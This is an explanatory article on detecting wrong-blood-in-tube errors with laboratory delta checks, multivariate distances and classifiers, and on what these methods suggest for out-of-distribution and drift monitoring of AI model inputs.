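# Detecting anomalous inputs before an AI system acts, using laboratory quality control methods

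## What laboratory checks and AI input monitors are for

Medical laboratories measure substances and cells in patients' samples, and doctors use the results to choose treatments. Some results are wrong because someone swapped two tubes, a sample spoiled in transit or an analyzer went out of adjustment. Laboratories therefore run a series of checks, many of them automatic, to stop suspect results before anyone acts on them. Machine learning software has a similar weakness, because a model computes an output for almost any input in the right format, including one that is wrong, implausible or unlike what its developers built it for. Such inputs are called anomalous, and acting on them may be harmful. An input monitor is a program meant to catch them before the system acts.

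*Right Patient, Wrong Sample* (Astion, 2006) describes a typical laboratory case. A phlebotomist woke a 54-year-old man in hospital on the morning of his knee surgery to draw blood. Hospital rules required a nurse or doctor to verify his identity and initial the label, but nobody was free during the shift change, so the phlebotomist got the initials from a nurse who had not helped identify him. The tubes carried the label of another patient on the floor. Later that morning, a technician noticed that the other patient's result for hemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in blood, differed sharply from the previous day's. She investigated and found that all the man's tubes had the wrong label, including the one for blood typing. He gave a new sample and was not harmed.

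The hemoglobin value belonged to a real person, and only the other patient's earlier result revealed the error. Without that comparison, doctors would have had a believable number for the wrong patient. Doctors do act on such numbers. *When Numbers Lie* (Zoubi, 2025) describes a patient who received transfusions and an endoscopy because a badly collected sample falsely indicated severe anemia. *Mismatched transfusion of 8 AB0-incompatible units of packed red blood cells* describes a laboratory that typed blood from tubes labeled with a critically ill woman's name as group A. Staff immediately transfused two group A units without a bedside test, and she received eight incompatible units in all.

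Like the doctor, a program that reads laboratory values from the hospital record receives a name and a number, and neither shows whose blood was in the tube. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, warned that a single bad input, such as an extreme laboratory result, can lead a model to a confident but wrong prediction. The knee patient's case is harder to detect because a value from the wrong person may not be extreme.

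### From order to report

Laboratory staff divide a test into a preanalytic phase (everything before measurement), an analytic phase (the measurement) and a postanalytic phase (the report and its use). The table shows one blood test at each phase. The errors in the table come from Astion's taxonomy and from the incident list in Jayanetti, Roxby and Badrick's *Key incidents identified by the Royal College of Pathologists of Australasia*.

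| Stage | What can go wrong | Where a check sits |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Wrong or illegible request | Staff call the requester |
| Collection | Wrong patient, wrong label, wrong container, dilution from a drip | Questions to the patient, wristband, barcode scan |
| Transport | Delay, wrong temperature, lost tube | Inspection on arrival |
| Reception | Entry under a patient with a similar name | Match of two identifiers on tube and request |
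| Analysis | Instrument or reagent fault; clotted or damaged sample | Control samples of known value, running averages of patients' results, measures of sample quality |
| Review | An earlier error now looks like an ordinary result | Limits on values, comparison with the patient's last result (the delta check), release by software rules (autoverification) or by a person |
| Report | Result goes to the wrong doctor, or nobody phones an urgent one through | Read-back by telephone, the doctor's own judgment |

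Most known errors arise before analysis, near the top of the table. *Pre-analytical phase errors constitute the vast majority of errors* (2025) counted 87,317 errors in a core laboratory that reported 37.7 million results over 17 months, or 0.23% of results. Of these errors, 98.4% arose before analysis, 0.5% during it and 1.1% after it. Hemolysis, the bursting of red cells in the sample, made up 70% of the total, but even without it, 94.6% of errors arose before analysis. The analyzer usually measures correctly, and the problem is usually in what someone put into it. However, the count includes only errors that staff or software noticed, and Astion cautioned hospital leaders against assuming that most harmful errors also arise before analysis.

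The early checks miss some errors. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* describes a European study in which observers found that phlebotomists failed to follow guidelines for identifying the patient in up to 16% of cases. The check at reception can catch a mix-up when the details on the tubes and the request form differ. HSIB, then England's investigator of patient safety incidents, examined a case in which a midwife, alone on a 12.5-hour shift, put Patient A's details on the tubes of both Patient A and Patient B. One set arrived with Patient B's request form, and the laboratory noticed the mismatch. Astion thinks the form in the knee patient's case probably carried the same wrong name as the tubes, which would have left no mismatch to find.

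### How often the tube holds someone else's blood

Laboratory staff use the term wrong blood in tube (WBIT) when the blood is not from the patient named on the label. Either the collector draws blood from the right patient but applies another patient's label, or draws blood from the wrong patient and applies the intended patient's label. Dunbar and Kaufman (2022), in *Factors associated with wrong blood in tube errors*, gathered 331 cases from 11 countries and found the two mistakes about equally common.

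Estimates of how often wrong-blood-in-tube errors occur range from about 1 in 3,500 samples to more than 4 in 1,000, a fifteenfold spread. In the Clinical Chemistry Podcast episode *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood* (2025), Brendan Graham, a data scientist at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, cites the low figure from earlier work. Dunbar and Kaufman cite 4.3 to 5.8 per 10,000. Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025), in *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, give about 1 in 1,000, which they think is too low.

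Much of the spread in estimates comes from how hard people looked for errors, since most estimates count only the errors somebody happened to notice. A blood bank has a good chance of noticing because it can compare a patient's blood group with the group on file, but it can still miss an error when the two patients involved share a group. Other departments have no such fixed marker to compare. In 2024, Jayanetti and colleagues collected incident reports on 55 million testing episodes, mostly Australian. They found that the worst-performing fifth of participants had at least 28 wrong-patient specimens per 100,000 episodes, and they note that the true rate may be higher because laboratories so rarely detect this error.

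The high figure comes from a deliberate search. *How many mislabelled samples go unidentified?* (2024) reports a pilot in which investigators determined the blood type of two or more blood-count tubes bearing the same patient's label. They found discrepancies at a rate of 3.17 per 1,000, in addition to the 1.15 per 1,000 mislabeled samples the laboratory already knew about. Their method also misses mix-ups between people with the same blood type. The estimate comes from one pilot at one institution, but it is the only one of these estimates that did not depend on someone becoming suspicious.

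Better detection can make a problem appear to grow. The National Comparative Audit of Blood Transfusion's *2022 Audit of Blood Sample Collection & Labelling* found 92 wrong-blood-in-tube (WBIT) incidents among 528,935 British transfusion samples in one month, about 1 in 5,700. An audit ten years earlier had found a lower rate. Between the two audits, hospitals began to require two separate blood-group tests before issuing group-specific red cells, and the auditors think this rule may have exposed errors that previously went undetected.

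The latest British count of wrong-blood-in-tube (WBIT) errors is the highest so far. In *Near Miss*, a chapter of the national transfusion safety scheme's report for 2025, Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy counted 992 WBIT errors among 1,370 near misses. Staff caught 115 of the 992 before testing, 329 during testing and 475 when authorizing the result; 49 were found only afterwards. In 336 of the 719 cases where the scheme knew both blood groups, the patient could have received incompatible red cells.

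### Anomalous inputs and drift in AI models

For a machine-learning model, the nearest counterpart to a bad sample is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which comes from a different source or population than the model's training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives the reason for OOD monitoring: deep neural networks tend to perform worse on data that do not resemble their training data. It also notes that researchers define "out of distribution" differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images but used at night, when brightness and contrast differ.

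Guan and colleagues define an anomaly formally. Let P_s be the distribution of the training data and P_t the distribution of the data in use. An anomaly is an input x* that comes from P_t but lies outside the support of P_s, the set of values that the training data could take. Nobody knows that set exactly for images or text, so a practical detector scores how unusual an input is and compares the score with a threshold.

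Drift is a change over time in the stream of inputs, and it may not be visible in any single input. To detect it, a monitor compares a recent window of data with a reference window. It measures the discrepancy δ between the reference and recent distributions and signals when δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε, where ε is a limit fixed in advance. Guan and colleagues describe drift as a cause of "soft failure", because performance usually declines gradually, and a single anomaly as a cause of "hard failure".

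Input monitoring cannot detect every change that matters. Guan and colleagues distinguish shifts by what changes in the relation between inputs X and correct answers Y. If a hospital uses a model trained on elderly patients for younger ones, the inputs change. An outbreak that makes a disease more common also changes the mix of inputs. But new clinical guidelines can change the correct answer for the same patient features. P(Y|X) then changes without any change in P(X), so a monitor that checks only X cannot detect the shift.

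OOD also does not mean the same as anomalous. The knee patient's hemoglobin result was wrong only for the person named on it, and would fall well within the training data of any model of adult blood counts. Conversely, an image from an unfamiliar scanner may be OOD, but a model may still handle it well.

### Plausible, changed or shifted

It helps to sort checks by the question their designers meant them to answer.

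- Is this input plausible? The check compares it with fixed limits or, for an AI model, with the training data. This needs no history, but an ordinary value from the wrong patient passes.
- Has it changed? Here the comparison is with an earlier value from the same source. That is how the technician found the mislabeled tubes. A patient with no earlier result is out of reach, and real illness also changes results.
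- Has the whole stream shifted? The check compares a summary of many recent inputs with a reference period. If an analyzer begins to read every hemoglobin 3% high, each result remains believable and few patients' values jump, yet the average moves. A single swapped tube barely touches that average.

### How much a flag is worth

Sensitivity is the share of real errors or anomalies that a check flags, and specificity is the share of sound inputs that it lets through. For single inputs, the false alarm rate is 1 minus specificity. For a chart that follows a stream, it is the share of checks that signal when nothing has changed. The person who receives a flag wants to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged inputs that are really anomalous. PPV depends on the prevalence, or how common anomalies are among all inputs.

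Suppose N inputs arrive. The anomalous ones number prevalence × N, and the check flags sensitivity × prevalence × N of them. The sound ones number (1 − prevalence) × N, and it wrongly flags (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × N. Divide the correct flags by all flags, and N cancels:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If 1 in every 1,000 tubes has an error, a batch of 100,000 contains 100 bad tubes. A check with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 90 of them, along with 999 (1%) of the 99,900 good tubes. Although the check's sensitivity and specificity both sound excellent, only 90 of its 1,089 flags are correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 8%.

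The PPV depends on the WBIT rate, which is uncertain. With the same check, a prevalence of 1 in 3,500 gives a PPV of 2.5%, and 4.3 in 1,000 gives 28%. Clinicians in Philadelphia told Graham's team that alerts would be useful only if about 20% of them were real. Reaching that level at a prevalence of 1 in 3,500 and 90% sensitivity requires a specificity of about 99.9%. A published PPV is therefore of little use without the prevalence used to calculate it. Sürmeli and colleagues, for instance, assumed 5 errors in 1,000.

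Sensitivity is hard to measure because it requires a count of the errors that were missed. Astion cites a survey of 120 institutions in which laboratories stopped 85% of mislabeled specimens before releasing a result, but such a survey can include only errors that someone eventually found. If the two rates in the blood-typing pilot can be added together, that laboratory had noticed only about 27% of its mislabeled samples. Although the pilot was small, its figure is the safer guide to what routine checks miss.

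### What to do with a flagged input

The laboratory needs a plan for handling the inputs that its threshold flags. Staff can repeat the measurement, which exposes a passing fault in the analyzer but can't detect WBIT, because the tube still holds the wrong patient's blood. They can hold the result and accept the delay, or ask the ward whether a transfusion or a bleed explains the change. They can also have someone recollect the sample, which comes closest to establishing whose blood it was but means another needle for the patient. In the 2022 audit, British laboratories rejected 23,584 transfusion samples for labeling errors in a single month, and each rejection could mean a delay or a second draw.

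Rosa and colleagues describe a case in which the response worked. A blood count showed low numbers of all types of blood cell, which did not match the patient's earlier results. A fresh sample confirmed that the first had come from someone else, and the laboratories also rejected the biochemistry and transfusion tubes from the same draw. In another of their cases, a midwife had registered a pregnant woman under the hospital number of a woman with the same name and year of birth. When confirming the details, the midwife noticed that the date of birth did not match, assumed this was a clerical error and changed the record to fit. The mix-up was discovered only when the blood group did not match the one on file.

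Too many false flags also make people less likely to respond. The Philadelphia clinicians could accept four false alerts for every real one, but Graham warned that they might stop reading the message if there were too many more. His team was still considering how to word an alert that conveys only a probability.

Designers of AI monitors face the same choice. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which concerns camera-assisted aircraft landing, describes out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as detecting and rejecting unsuitable inputs. After the monitor rejects an image, the aircraft still has to land, so designers must also decide what will guide it.

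## Comparing a result with the patient's last one: the delta check

A delta check is a rule that flags a result if it differs too much from the same patient's previous result. The technician in the knee patient's case made this comparison by eye. Laboratory software now makes it automatically and holds a flagged result until someone reviews it. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* (Hong, Cho and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to Nosanchuk and Gottmann, who proposed it in 1974 to find misidentified specimens. Ladenson ran the comparison on a computer a year later. The principle has hardly changed since, but laboratories still do not agree on which tests to apply it to or how large a change should trigger a flag. Amy Karger, a clinical chemist, told the podcast JALM Talk that even the guideline on delta checks gives no standard list, because each laboratory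 has its own instruments, patients and errors.

### Four ways to measure a change

Laboratories use four versions of the delta check. Let x₁ be the previous result, x₂ the current one and t the number of days between the two samples. In the example used here, a patient's creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear, rises from 80 to 100 µmol/L in two days.

| Version | Formula | Example |
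|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | x₂ − x₁ | 20 µmol/L |
| Percentage difference | 100 × (x₂ − x₁) / x₁ | 25% |
| Absolute difference per day | (x₂ − x₁) / t | 10 µmol/L per day |
| Percentage difference per day | 100 × (x₂ − x₁) / (x₁ × t) | 12.5% per day |

The choice of version can decide whether a result passes. Ovens and Naugler (2012), in *How useful are delta checks in the 21st century?*, took two creatinine limits from the literature, 11 µmol/L and 50%. The result of the patient in the example fails the first and passes the second.

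Percentage changes also differ for rises and falls of the same size. A rise from 50 to 100 is a change of +100%, but a fall from 100 to 50 is only −50%. Many laboratories therefore set separate limits for rises and falls. A limit also applies only to the formula used to calculate it. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, had to recalculate all their limits because the earlier ones came from a formula that divided by the lower of the two results, regardless of which came first.

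### Setting the limit

One way to set delta check limits is to measure how much patients' results usually change. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro took a year of inpatient results from a 900-bed hospital in Barcelona and calculated the percentage difference between each patient's consecutive results. They set the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles, which were −25% and +40% for creatinine, ±4% for sodium, and −37% and +68% for glucose. One pair in ten falls outside such limits whether or not anything is wrong, so the workload is fixed in advance. They call the 10% arbitrary and say they chose it with regard to how many results their staff could review. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Usefulness of biological variation in the establishment of delta check limits*, used 1.5 million pairs and chose more extreme percentiles, which flag 5% or 1% of pairs.

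The other method builds the limit from known sources of variation. Two sound results from one person differ because the analyzer is imprecise and because the quantity itself goes up and down. The coefficient of variation (CV) expresses each effect as a standard deviation in percent of the mean. Variances add, so a single result has the variance CV_A² + CV_I², where A stands for analytical and I for within-person variation. The difference between two results has twice that variance, and so 1.414 (the square root of 2) times the standard deviation. Multiplying by a factor z gives the reference change value:

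RCV = 1.414 × z × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

With z = 1.96, chance alone should push 5% of sound pairs over the limit, and with z = 2.58 only 1%. Hong and colleagues, at a large hospital in Seoul, put the analytical CV for creatinine at 4.59% and the within-person CV at 5.95%. The square root of the sum of their squares is 7.51%, so the limit for z = 1.96 is 1.414 × 1.96 × 7.51%, or 20.8%. The patient's 25% rise in creatinine would exceed this limit but not the 27.4% limit for z = 2.58.

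The limits depend on the values put into the formula. In *The EuBIVAS project*, Carobene, Marino and colleagues drew blood from 91 healthy people every week for ten weeks and measured creatinine by two chemical methods, one much less precise than the other. In *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues (2026) used the share of failed checks to monitor the analyzer itself, and their method was moderately precise. The table applies the formula to all four pairs of values.

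| Source of the values | CV_A | CV_I | RCV, z = 1.96 | RCV, z = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carobene and colleagues, enzymatic method | 1.1% | 4.4% | 12.6% | 16.5% |
| Yilmaz and colleagues | 2.5% | 4.7% | 14.8% | 19.4% |
| Carobene and colleagues, alkaline picrate method | 4.4% | 4.7% | 17.8% | 23.5% |
| Hong and colleagues | 4.59% | 5.95% | 20.8% | 27.4% |

All of these limits are tight for hospital inpatients. Hong and colleagues tested theirs on 491,699 pairs of inpatient results for 17 analytes. For creatinine, 15.9% of pairs exceeded the limit meant to flag 5%, and 8.2% exceeded the limit meant to flag 1%. The hospital's existing rule, which allowed a rise of 50% or a fall of 36%, flagged 2.1%. Published figures for within-person variation describe people in a steady state, whereas inpatients are ill and their treatment is often meant to change the values being measured. Percentile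 limits are wider because they already include the variation caused by illness and treatment.

One way Hong and colleagues tried to reduce the flags was to ignore any pair in which both results were normal. This cut the share of pairs flagged from 13.2% to 2.3% for cholesterol, but only from 8.2% to 7.1% for creatinine. It also meant that a swap between two patients with normal values could no longer be flagged. They could not measure that loss because they counted how many pairs each rule flagged and had no record of which pairs contained an error.

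### Why red cell volume works and glucose does not

A delta check can expose a swapped tube only if people differ from each other by more than each person's own results vary. Westgard QC's *Biological Variation Data for setting Quality Specifications* gives serum iron as an example of an analyte that fails this condition. In six daily samples from each of four healthy people, iron ranged from 8 to 22, 9 to 27, 11 to 27 and 10 to 25 µmol/L, so a result of 18 could have come from any of them. Creatinine meets the condition because it varies little within a person and a lot between people.

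The index of individuality measures this by dividing the within-person CV by the between-person CV (CV_I / CV_G). A low value is good for a delta check, and Hong and colleagues cite 0.60 as the usual cutoff. Eugene Harris introduced the index in 1974, and *The index of individuality is often a misinterpreted quantity characteristic* (1999) gives a fuller version that includes the analyzer's imprecision: √(CV_A² + CV_I²) / CV_G.

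The share of swapped tubes that the check catches depends heavily on the index. Suppose that results follow a normal distribution and that the laboratory sets its limit so that 5% of pairs from the same patient fail. If the second tube holds another patient's blood, the difference also includes between-person variation, which multiplies its standard deviation by √(1 + 1/index²). The check would then catch 57% of swaps with an index of 0.3, 31% with an index of 0.6 (the accepted cutoff), and 11% with an index of 1.4.

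*Relationship between biological variation and delta check rules performance* (2020) models the same relation in general form, with within-person variation governing specificity and between-person variation governing sensitivity. In real laboratory data, sensitivity was about as the model predicted, but specificity was lower. The paper's suggested explanation is that some patients vary more than others, which fits what happened in Seoul.

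Mean corpuscular volume (MCV), the average volume of a patient's red cells, is the standard example of a good analyte for delta checks. Red cells circulate for about four months, so their average size can hardly change within days unless the patient receives a transfusion. In Barcelona, nine in ten pairs of MCV results agreed to within 4%. Croatia's national recommendations, *Post-analytical laboratory work*, list MCV among the analytes with little day-to-day variation and a low index.

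Glucose changes with every meal and every dose of insulin. In Hong and colleagues' data, 35% of inpatient glucose pairs exceeded the 99% limit, more than four times the share for creatinine. Yet the within-person CV they took from a public database was only 5.6% for glucose, slightly below that of creatinine. An index calculated from such figures would therefore make glucose look better suited to delta checks than it is. With a limit wide enough for real hospital patients, such as Barcelona's +68%, most values from a different patient pass the check.

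The index is a rough guide even for better analytes. In *Optimized Delta Check Rules for Detecting Misidentified Specimens in Children*, Tan, Markus and colleagues (2020) evaluated delta checks for 57 laboratory tests on reshuffled results. They found that a test's index did little to predict how accurately its delta check detected misidentified samples.

### What happens when researchers swap results on purpose

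Ovens and Naugler swapped patients' results deliberately so they could count the swaps each rule missed. They collected just over 8,000 pairs of results for each of five analytes from hospital inpatients in Calgary. The two samples in each pair were taken at most 96 hours apart. A program then exchanged the second results of randomly chosen patients until 1% of the data was wrong. They ran six published rules on each analyte and repeated every run ten times.

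Specificity ranged from 50% to more than 99%, and most sensitivities were below 20%. The table gives seven of the thirty combinations. The last column gives each rule's PPV at a mix-up rate of 1 in 1,000, calculated with the formula from the previous section. The article prints the creatinine limits in mmol/L, which must be a mistake for µmol/L.

| Analyte | Limit | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV at 1 in 1,000 |
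|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | −8.1 to +8.7 µmol/L per day | 82.8% | 50.0% | 0.2% |
| Creatinine | 11 µmol/L | 77.7% | 69.2% | 0.3% |
| Creatinine | 50% | 26.0% | 97.8% | 1.2% |
| Sodium | 7 mmol/L | 20.4% | 97.4% | 0.8% |
| Potassium | 20% | 18.6% | 93.6% | 0.3% |
| Chloride | 7% | 10.5% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| Bicarbonate | 7 mmol/L | 16.6% | 98.0% | 0.8% |

Ovens and Naugler attribute the pattern to physiology. Everyone's body keeps sodium, potassium and chloride within a narrow range, so a stranger's sodium is usually close to the patient's own. Creatinine depends on muscle mass and kidney function, which vary widely between people, so creatinine rules caught up to 82.8% of the swaps. However, the rule that caught the most also flagged half of all sound results.

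The published predictive values are higher than the ones in the table because Ovens and Naugler combined the highest sensitivity they found, 82.8% for creatinine, with the highest specificity, 99.4%, which belonged to a different rule. They report a PPV of 58% if 1 sample in 100 is a mix-up, 12% at 1 in 1,000 and 1.4% at 1 in 10,000, and they conclude that the value becomes negligible at realistic rates. Using each rule's own sensitivity and specificity supports that conclusion more strongly, since none of the thirty rules then has a PPV above 1.2% at 1 in 1,000. The best of them, a 50% change in creatinine, would have a PPV between 0.3% and about 5% over the range of wrong-blood-in-tube (WBIT) estimates in the previous section.

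Random swaps may also be easier to catch than real ones. Real mix-ups often involve patients on the same ward, as the knee patient's did, and those patients may have similar illnesses and results.

Ovens and Naugler did not test MCV, but Strathmann, Baird and Hoffman did in a 2011 simulation with historical results. Straseski's *What limits should I use for my delta checks?* summarizes the simulation. MCV had the highest PPV for mislabeled specimens and the fewest false positives, and the customary limits for sodium and potassium were unlikely to find any mislabeled specimens. Strathmann and colleagues also found that rules did not transfer between institutions. For example, a limit on hematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells take up, performed badly at a center for cancer and transplant patients.

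Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro tested their Barcelona limits on 43 real reports that the laboratory knew to be wrong, 31 because intravenous fluid had contaminated the sample and 12 because of a wrong label. No single analyte caught all 43. Among the mislabeled reports, creatinine caught 10 of 12, potassium 6, MCV 4 and glucose 3. Albumin caught all 5 reports that included it. A combination of potassium, albumin, creatinine, glucose and hemoglobin caught all 43.

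This perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because staff had found all 43 errors through the laboratory's ordinary review, so the test excluded any errors too subtle for that review. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro also acknowledge that they did not measure false positives. By design, each limit flags about 10% of pairs. If the five analytes varied independently, 41% of sound reports would exceed at least one limit (1 − 0.9⁵). The true share is probably lower, because analytes tend to move together, but it would still be far too many reports to recheck. Classifiers that weigh several analytes jointly are an attempt to keep the sensitivity with fewer false positives.

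MCV's detection of 4 out of 12 swaps also does not contradict the 2011 simulation, because a rule that misses most swaps can still have a good PPV if it rarely flags sound results.

### Wider limits and longer time windows

Ovens and Naugler tested the per-day creatinine rule at two limits. Widening the limit from about 8 to 17.7 µmol/L per day lowered sensitivity from 82.8% to 67.0% and raised specificity from 50.0% to 72.2%. In a batch of 100,000 results with 100 swaps, the narrow limit would catch 83 swaps and wrongly flag about 50,000 sound results, while the wider limit would catch 67 and wrongly flag about 28,000. Widening therefore removes nearly half of the false flags but roughly doubles the number of missed swaps, and it still leaves far too many flags to investigate. In children, Tan and colleagues found that sensitivity fell quickly as limits widened. Each test's accuracy at its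 best limit was between 0.50 and 0.81, where a coin toss would score 0.50 on equal numbers of sound and shuffled pairs.

Most laboratories also set a time window and ignore an earlier result that is too old. In *Impact of delta check time intervals on error detection capability*, Tan, Markus and Loh (2020) compared intervals from one day to one year for 44 laboratory tests, with each limit set to give 90% specificity overall. For nearly every test, neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate differed detectably from the overall figure, although one would expect more false flags over longer intervals because a patient's condition has more time to change. The exceptions were MCV and a related red cell measure in children, for which false positives became rarer at one year. They concluded that no single window is best.

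If that holds elsewhere, a laboratory loses little by accepting older results for comparison, and it can check more patients. In Barcelona, only 46 to 63% of inpatient results, depending on the analyte, had an earlier value to compare with, and Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro expect the share to be lower for outpatients. Hong and colleagues, however, argue that the check should allow for the time between samples for some liver enzymes, particularly in outpatients, whose samples are taken further apart.

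Dividing by time is a poor way to make that allowance when looking for swaps. If a stranger's creatinine is 80 µmol/L higher than the patient's own, a swap one day after the last sample gives a change of 80 µmol/L per day, which fails all the limits above. After 20 days, the same swap gives 4 µmol/L per day and passes. The trade publisher G2 Intelligence describes a study of WBIT errors in which the rate of change performed worse than the plain difference for every analyte. In that study, creatinine had a specificity of 74% at 80% sensitivity, slightly better than in Calgary.

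### Is the check still worth running?

Critics say the delta check has outlived its purpose. Barcodes and patient wristbands have made mix-ups rare, and Ovens and Naugler questioned whether the few that remain justify the work of following up false flags. Gruenberg, Stein and Karger (2018), in *Determining the utility of creatinine delta checks*, tested this on a month of real results. Of 23,410 creatinine values, 254 had changed by at least 60%. After reading the patients' charts, they attributed 232 of the changes to disease or dialysis and 3 to laboratory error. Staff had missed those three errors at the time, so the check would have helped, but it would have required about 85 chart reviews for each useful flag.

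The largest survey, a College of American Pathologists study of 6,541 alerts from 49 laboratories, had similar results. Ford (2015), in the magazine *CAP Today*, reports that staff identified 240 testing problems, of which only 11 were misidentified specimens. The median laboratory had three alerts per 1,000 tests. At these rates, a laboratory the size of Calgary's, with 15.8 million chemistry tests a year, would have about 47,000 alerts annually, and roughly 80 of them would reveal a misidentified specimen. Whether that justifies the work of checking every alert depends on how many of the 80 would have led to harm, which none of these studies measured.

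The critics' weakest claim is that mix-ups have become rare. The blood-typing pilot in the previous section found more than 3 undetected mislabeled samples per 1,000. But even at such rates, the best PPV of a delta check on one analyte is only about 5%, so the critics could still be right that it is a poor detector of mix-ups.

Defenders largely concede this and point to other uses. Kampfrath (2017), in *Delta Checks Checkup*, agrees that barcodes have sharply reduced mislabeling but calls the check indispensable, because most of its correct flags now come from samples that are too small, in the wrong type of tube or contaminated with intravenous fluid. Ford's figures partly support him. Investigators found a problem behind 14% of potassium alerts and 11.9% of sodium alerts, but only 2.5% of creatinine alerts. The order was reversed in the Calgary simulation because its only errors were swapped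 samples. A laboratory therefore has to decide which error it is looking for before it chooses the analytes. Laboratories would also have found some of these problems without a delta check. The most common problem in Ford's account was interference from burst red cells, fat or bile pigment, and laboratories can measure burst red cells in a sample directly.

Defenders also see value in alerts caused by real changes in the patient. *Delta checks in the clinical laboratory*, a review by Randell and Yenice (2019), concedes that the check finds few errors for the time it takes. It suggests using the same calculation to spot kidney injury from a rise in creatinine, dangerously fast shifts in sodium, and heart damage in patients with chest pain. By that standard, most of the 232 changes that Gruenberg and colleagues attributed to disease or dialysis might count as successes. But a laboratory should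 hold a result it suspects is wrong, while a doctor needs to see a sudden real change as soon as possible. According to lecture slides from ARUP, a reference laboratory in Utah, more than 75% of alerts come from real changes in the patient, so holding every flagged result would mostly delay correct and sometimes urgent results.

Croatia's more recent *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* keep the delta check but limit it to frequently ordered tests with a low index of individuality. The evidence supports limiting it at least this much.

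### What the rule takes for granted

A delta check works only if the patient's identity is known, the earlier result is reliable and the measured quantity stays fairly stable. The same conditions must hold when the method is applied to other inputs, such as the scans or records that an AI model receives.

The software finds the earlier result through the name and number on the record, so the check can fail if the record is wrong. For the pregnant woman whom a midwife registered under another woman's hospital number, a delta check would have compared her blood with the other woman's earlier results. A large difference might have exposed the mistake. But once her own results were in the wrong file, her next sample would have matched them.

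The earlier result may be the wrong one. In Ford's account, 23.8% of the problems lay in the previous sample, yet staff checked the current sample 36 times as often as the previous one. Ron Schifman, one of the investigators, suspected that fetching an old tube was too much trouble. If another patient's result is reported by mistake on Monday, the patient's own result on Tuesday may be flagged, and staff may then doubt the correct value. Collecting a new sample does not show which result was wrong, because the new result will also differ from Monday's. In the same study, 69.4% of the samples that staff collected again still failed the delta check, as would happen if either the patient had really changed or the earlier result was wrong.

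How stable a result is depends on the patient as much as on the analyte. Dialysis removes creatinine, urea and potassium from the blood within hours, and delta checks commonly use all three. Kampfrath's hospital in San Jose therefore set separate limits for its kidney unit. When his team tried the other wards' tighter limits on the kidney patients, the number of flags doubled.

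## Classifiers that detect wrong blood in tube

A delta check compares one analyte at a time, but a single blood count gives at least nine values. If the tube holds another person's blood, several of these values usually change together. A laboratory can combine the changes into one score and hold the result if the score is too high. Older methods calculate the score with a fixed formula. Newer ones use a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort inputs into classes, in this case pairs of samples from one person and pairs from two people.

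### One distance for several changes

If five unrelated analytes have each changed by 1.9 times the standard deviation (SD) of their usual changes, five separate delta checks with limits at 1.96 SD would not flag any of them. Yet all five changes together are unlikely to be due to chance. Measured in SDs, their squares add up to 18, and if changes follow a normal distribution, fewer than 1 in 200 pairs of samples from the same person reach that sum.

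Many analytes are related, however, and the Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

D² = dᵀ S⁻¹ d

Here d is the list of changes, and S is their covariance matrix, which records how much each change varies in sound pairs and how closely the changes move together. For two analytes with changes z₁ and z₂, measured in SDs, and a correlation r between them, the formula becomes:

D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

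Red cell count and hemoglobin, for example, fall together when a patient bleeds or receives fluid, because each cell still carries the same amount of hemoglobin. If their correlation is 0.9, D² is 2.4 when both fall by 1.5 SD, but 45 when the count falls by 1.5 SD and hemoglobin rises by 1.5 SD. A limit of 9.2 would flag 1% of sound pairs, so the first result passes and the second fails, although two separate delta checks would pass both. In the second case each cell carries more hemoglobin than before, which rarely happens within days in one patient but is an ordinary difference between two people.

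Iizuka, Kume and Kitamura published a multivariate delta check for specimen mix-ups as early as 1982. *Evaluation of the Mahalanobis' generalized distance method of quality control* describes a program that measured the Mahalanobis distance between a patient's present and previous results as part of a laboratory's daily routine.

One drawback is that the distance needs the same set of tests every time, and doctors order different tests for different patients. Yamashita, Ichihara and Miyamoto (2013), in *A novel weighted cumulative delta-check method*, gave up the correlations in exchange for a score that works with any mix of five or more tests. They rescale each result so that the limits of the normal range lie at −1.96 and +1.96, and then take a weighted average of the changes Dᵢ:

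index = Σ wᵢ|Dᵢ| / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/SDᵢ²

SDᵢ is the usual size of a change in analyte i. It was 0.21 for mean corpuscular volume (MCV) and 0.74 for glucose in male patients, so a change in MCV counts about 12 times as much as an equal change in glucose. With only these two analytes, the index is 0.24 if glucose changes by 2 units and MCV by 0.1, but 1.86 if MCV changes by 2 and glucose by 0.1.

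To test the index, Yamashita and colleagues made false pairs by matching records of different patients from the same day, and chose cutoffs that flagged 5% of correct pairs. The index flagged 84.8% of the false pairs when it used eight blood-count values and 74.8% when it used nine chemistry tests. When the blood-count values were weighted equally, it flagged 76.2%. Accuracy rose with the number of tests up to about ten and then leveled off.

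This is far more sensitive than the delta checks in the Calgary simulation, where the 50% creatinine rule caught 26% of swaps. But at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a check that catches 84.8% of errors and flags 5% of sound pairs has a positive predictive value (PPV) of only 1.7%. Yamashita and colleagues also found that extreme changes were much more common than a normal distribution predicts, so a limit based on that distribution flags more sound pairs than intended.

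### Training on simulated errors

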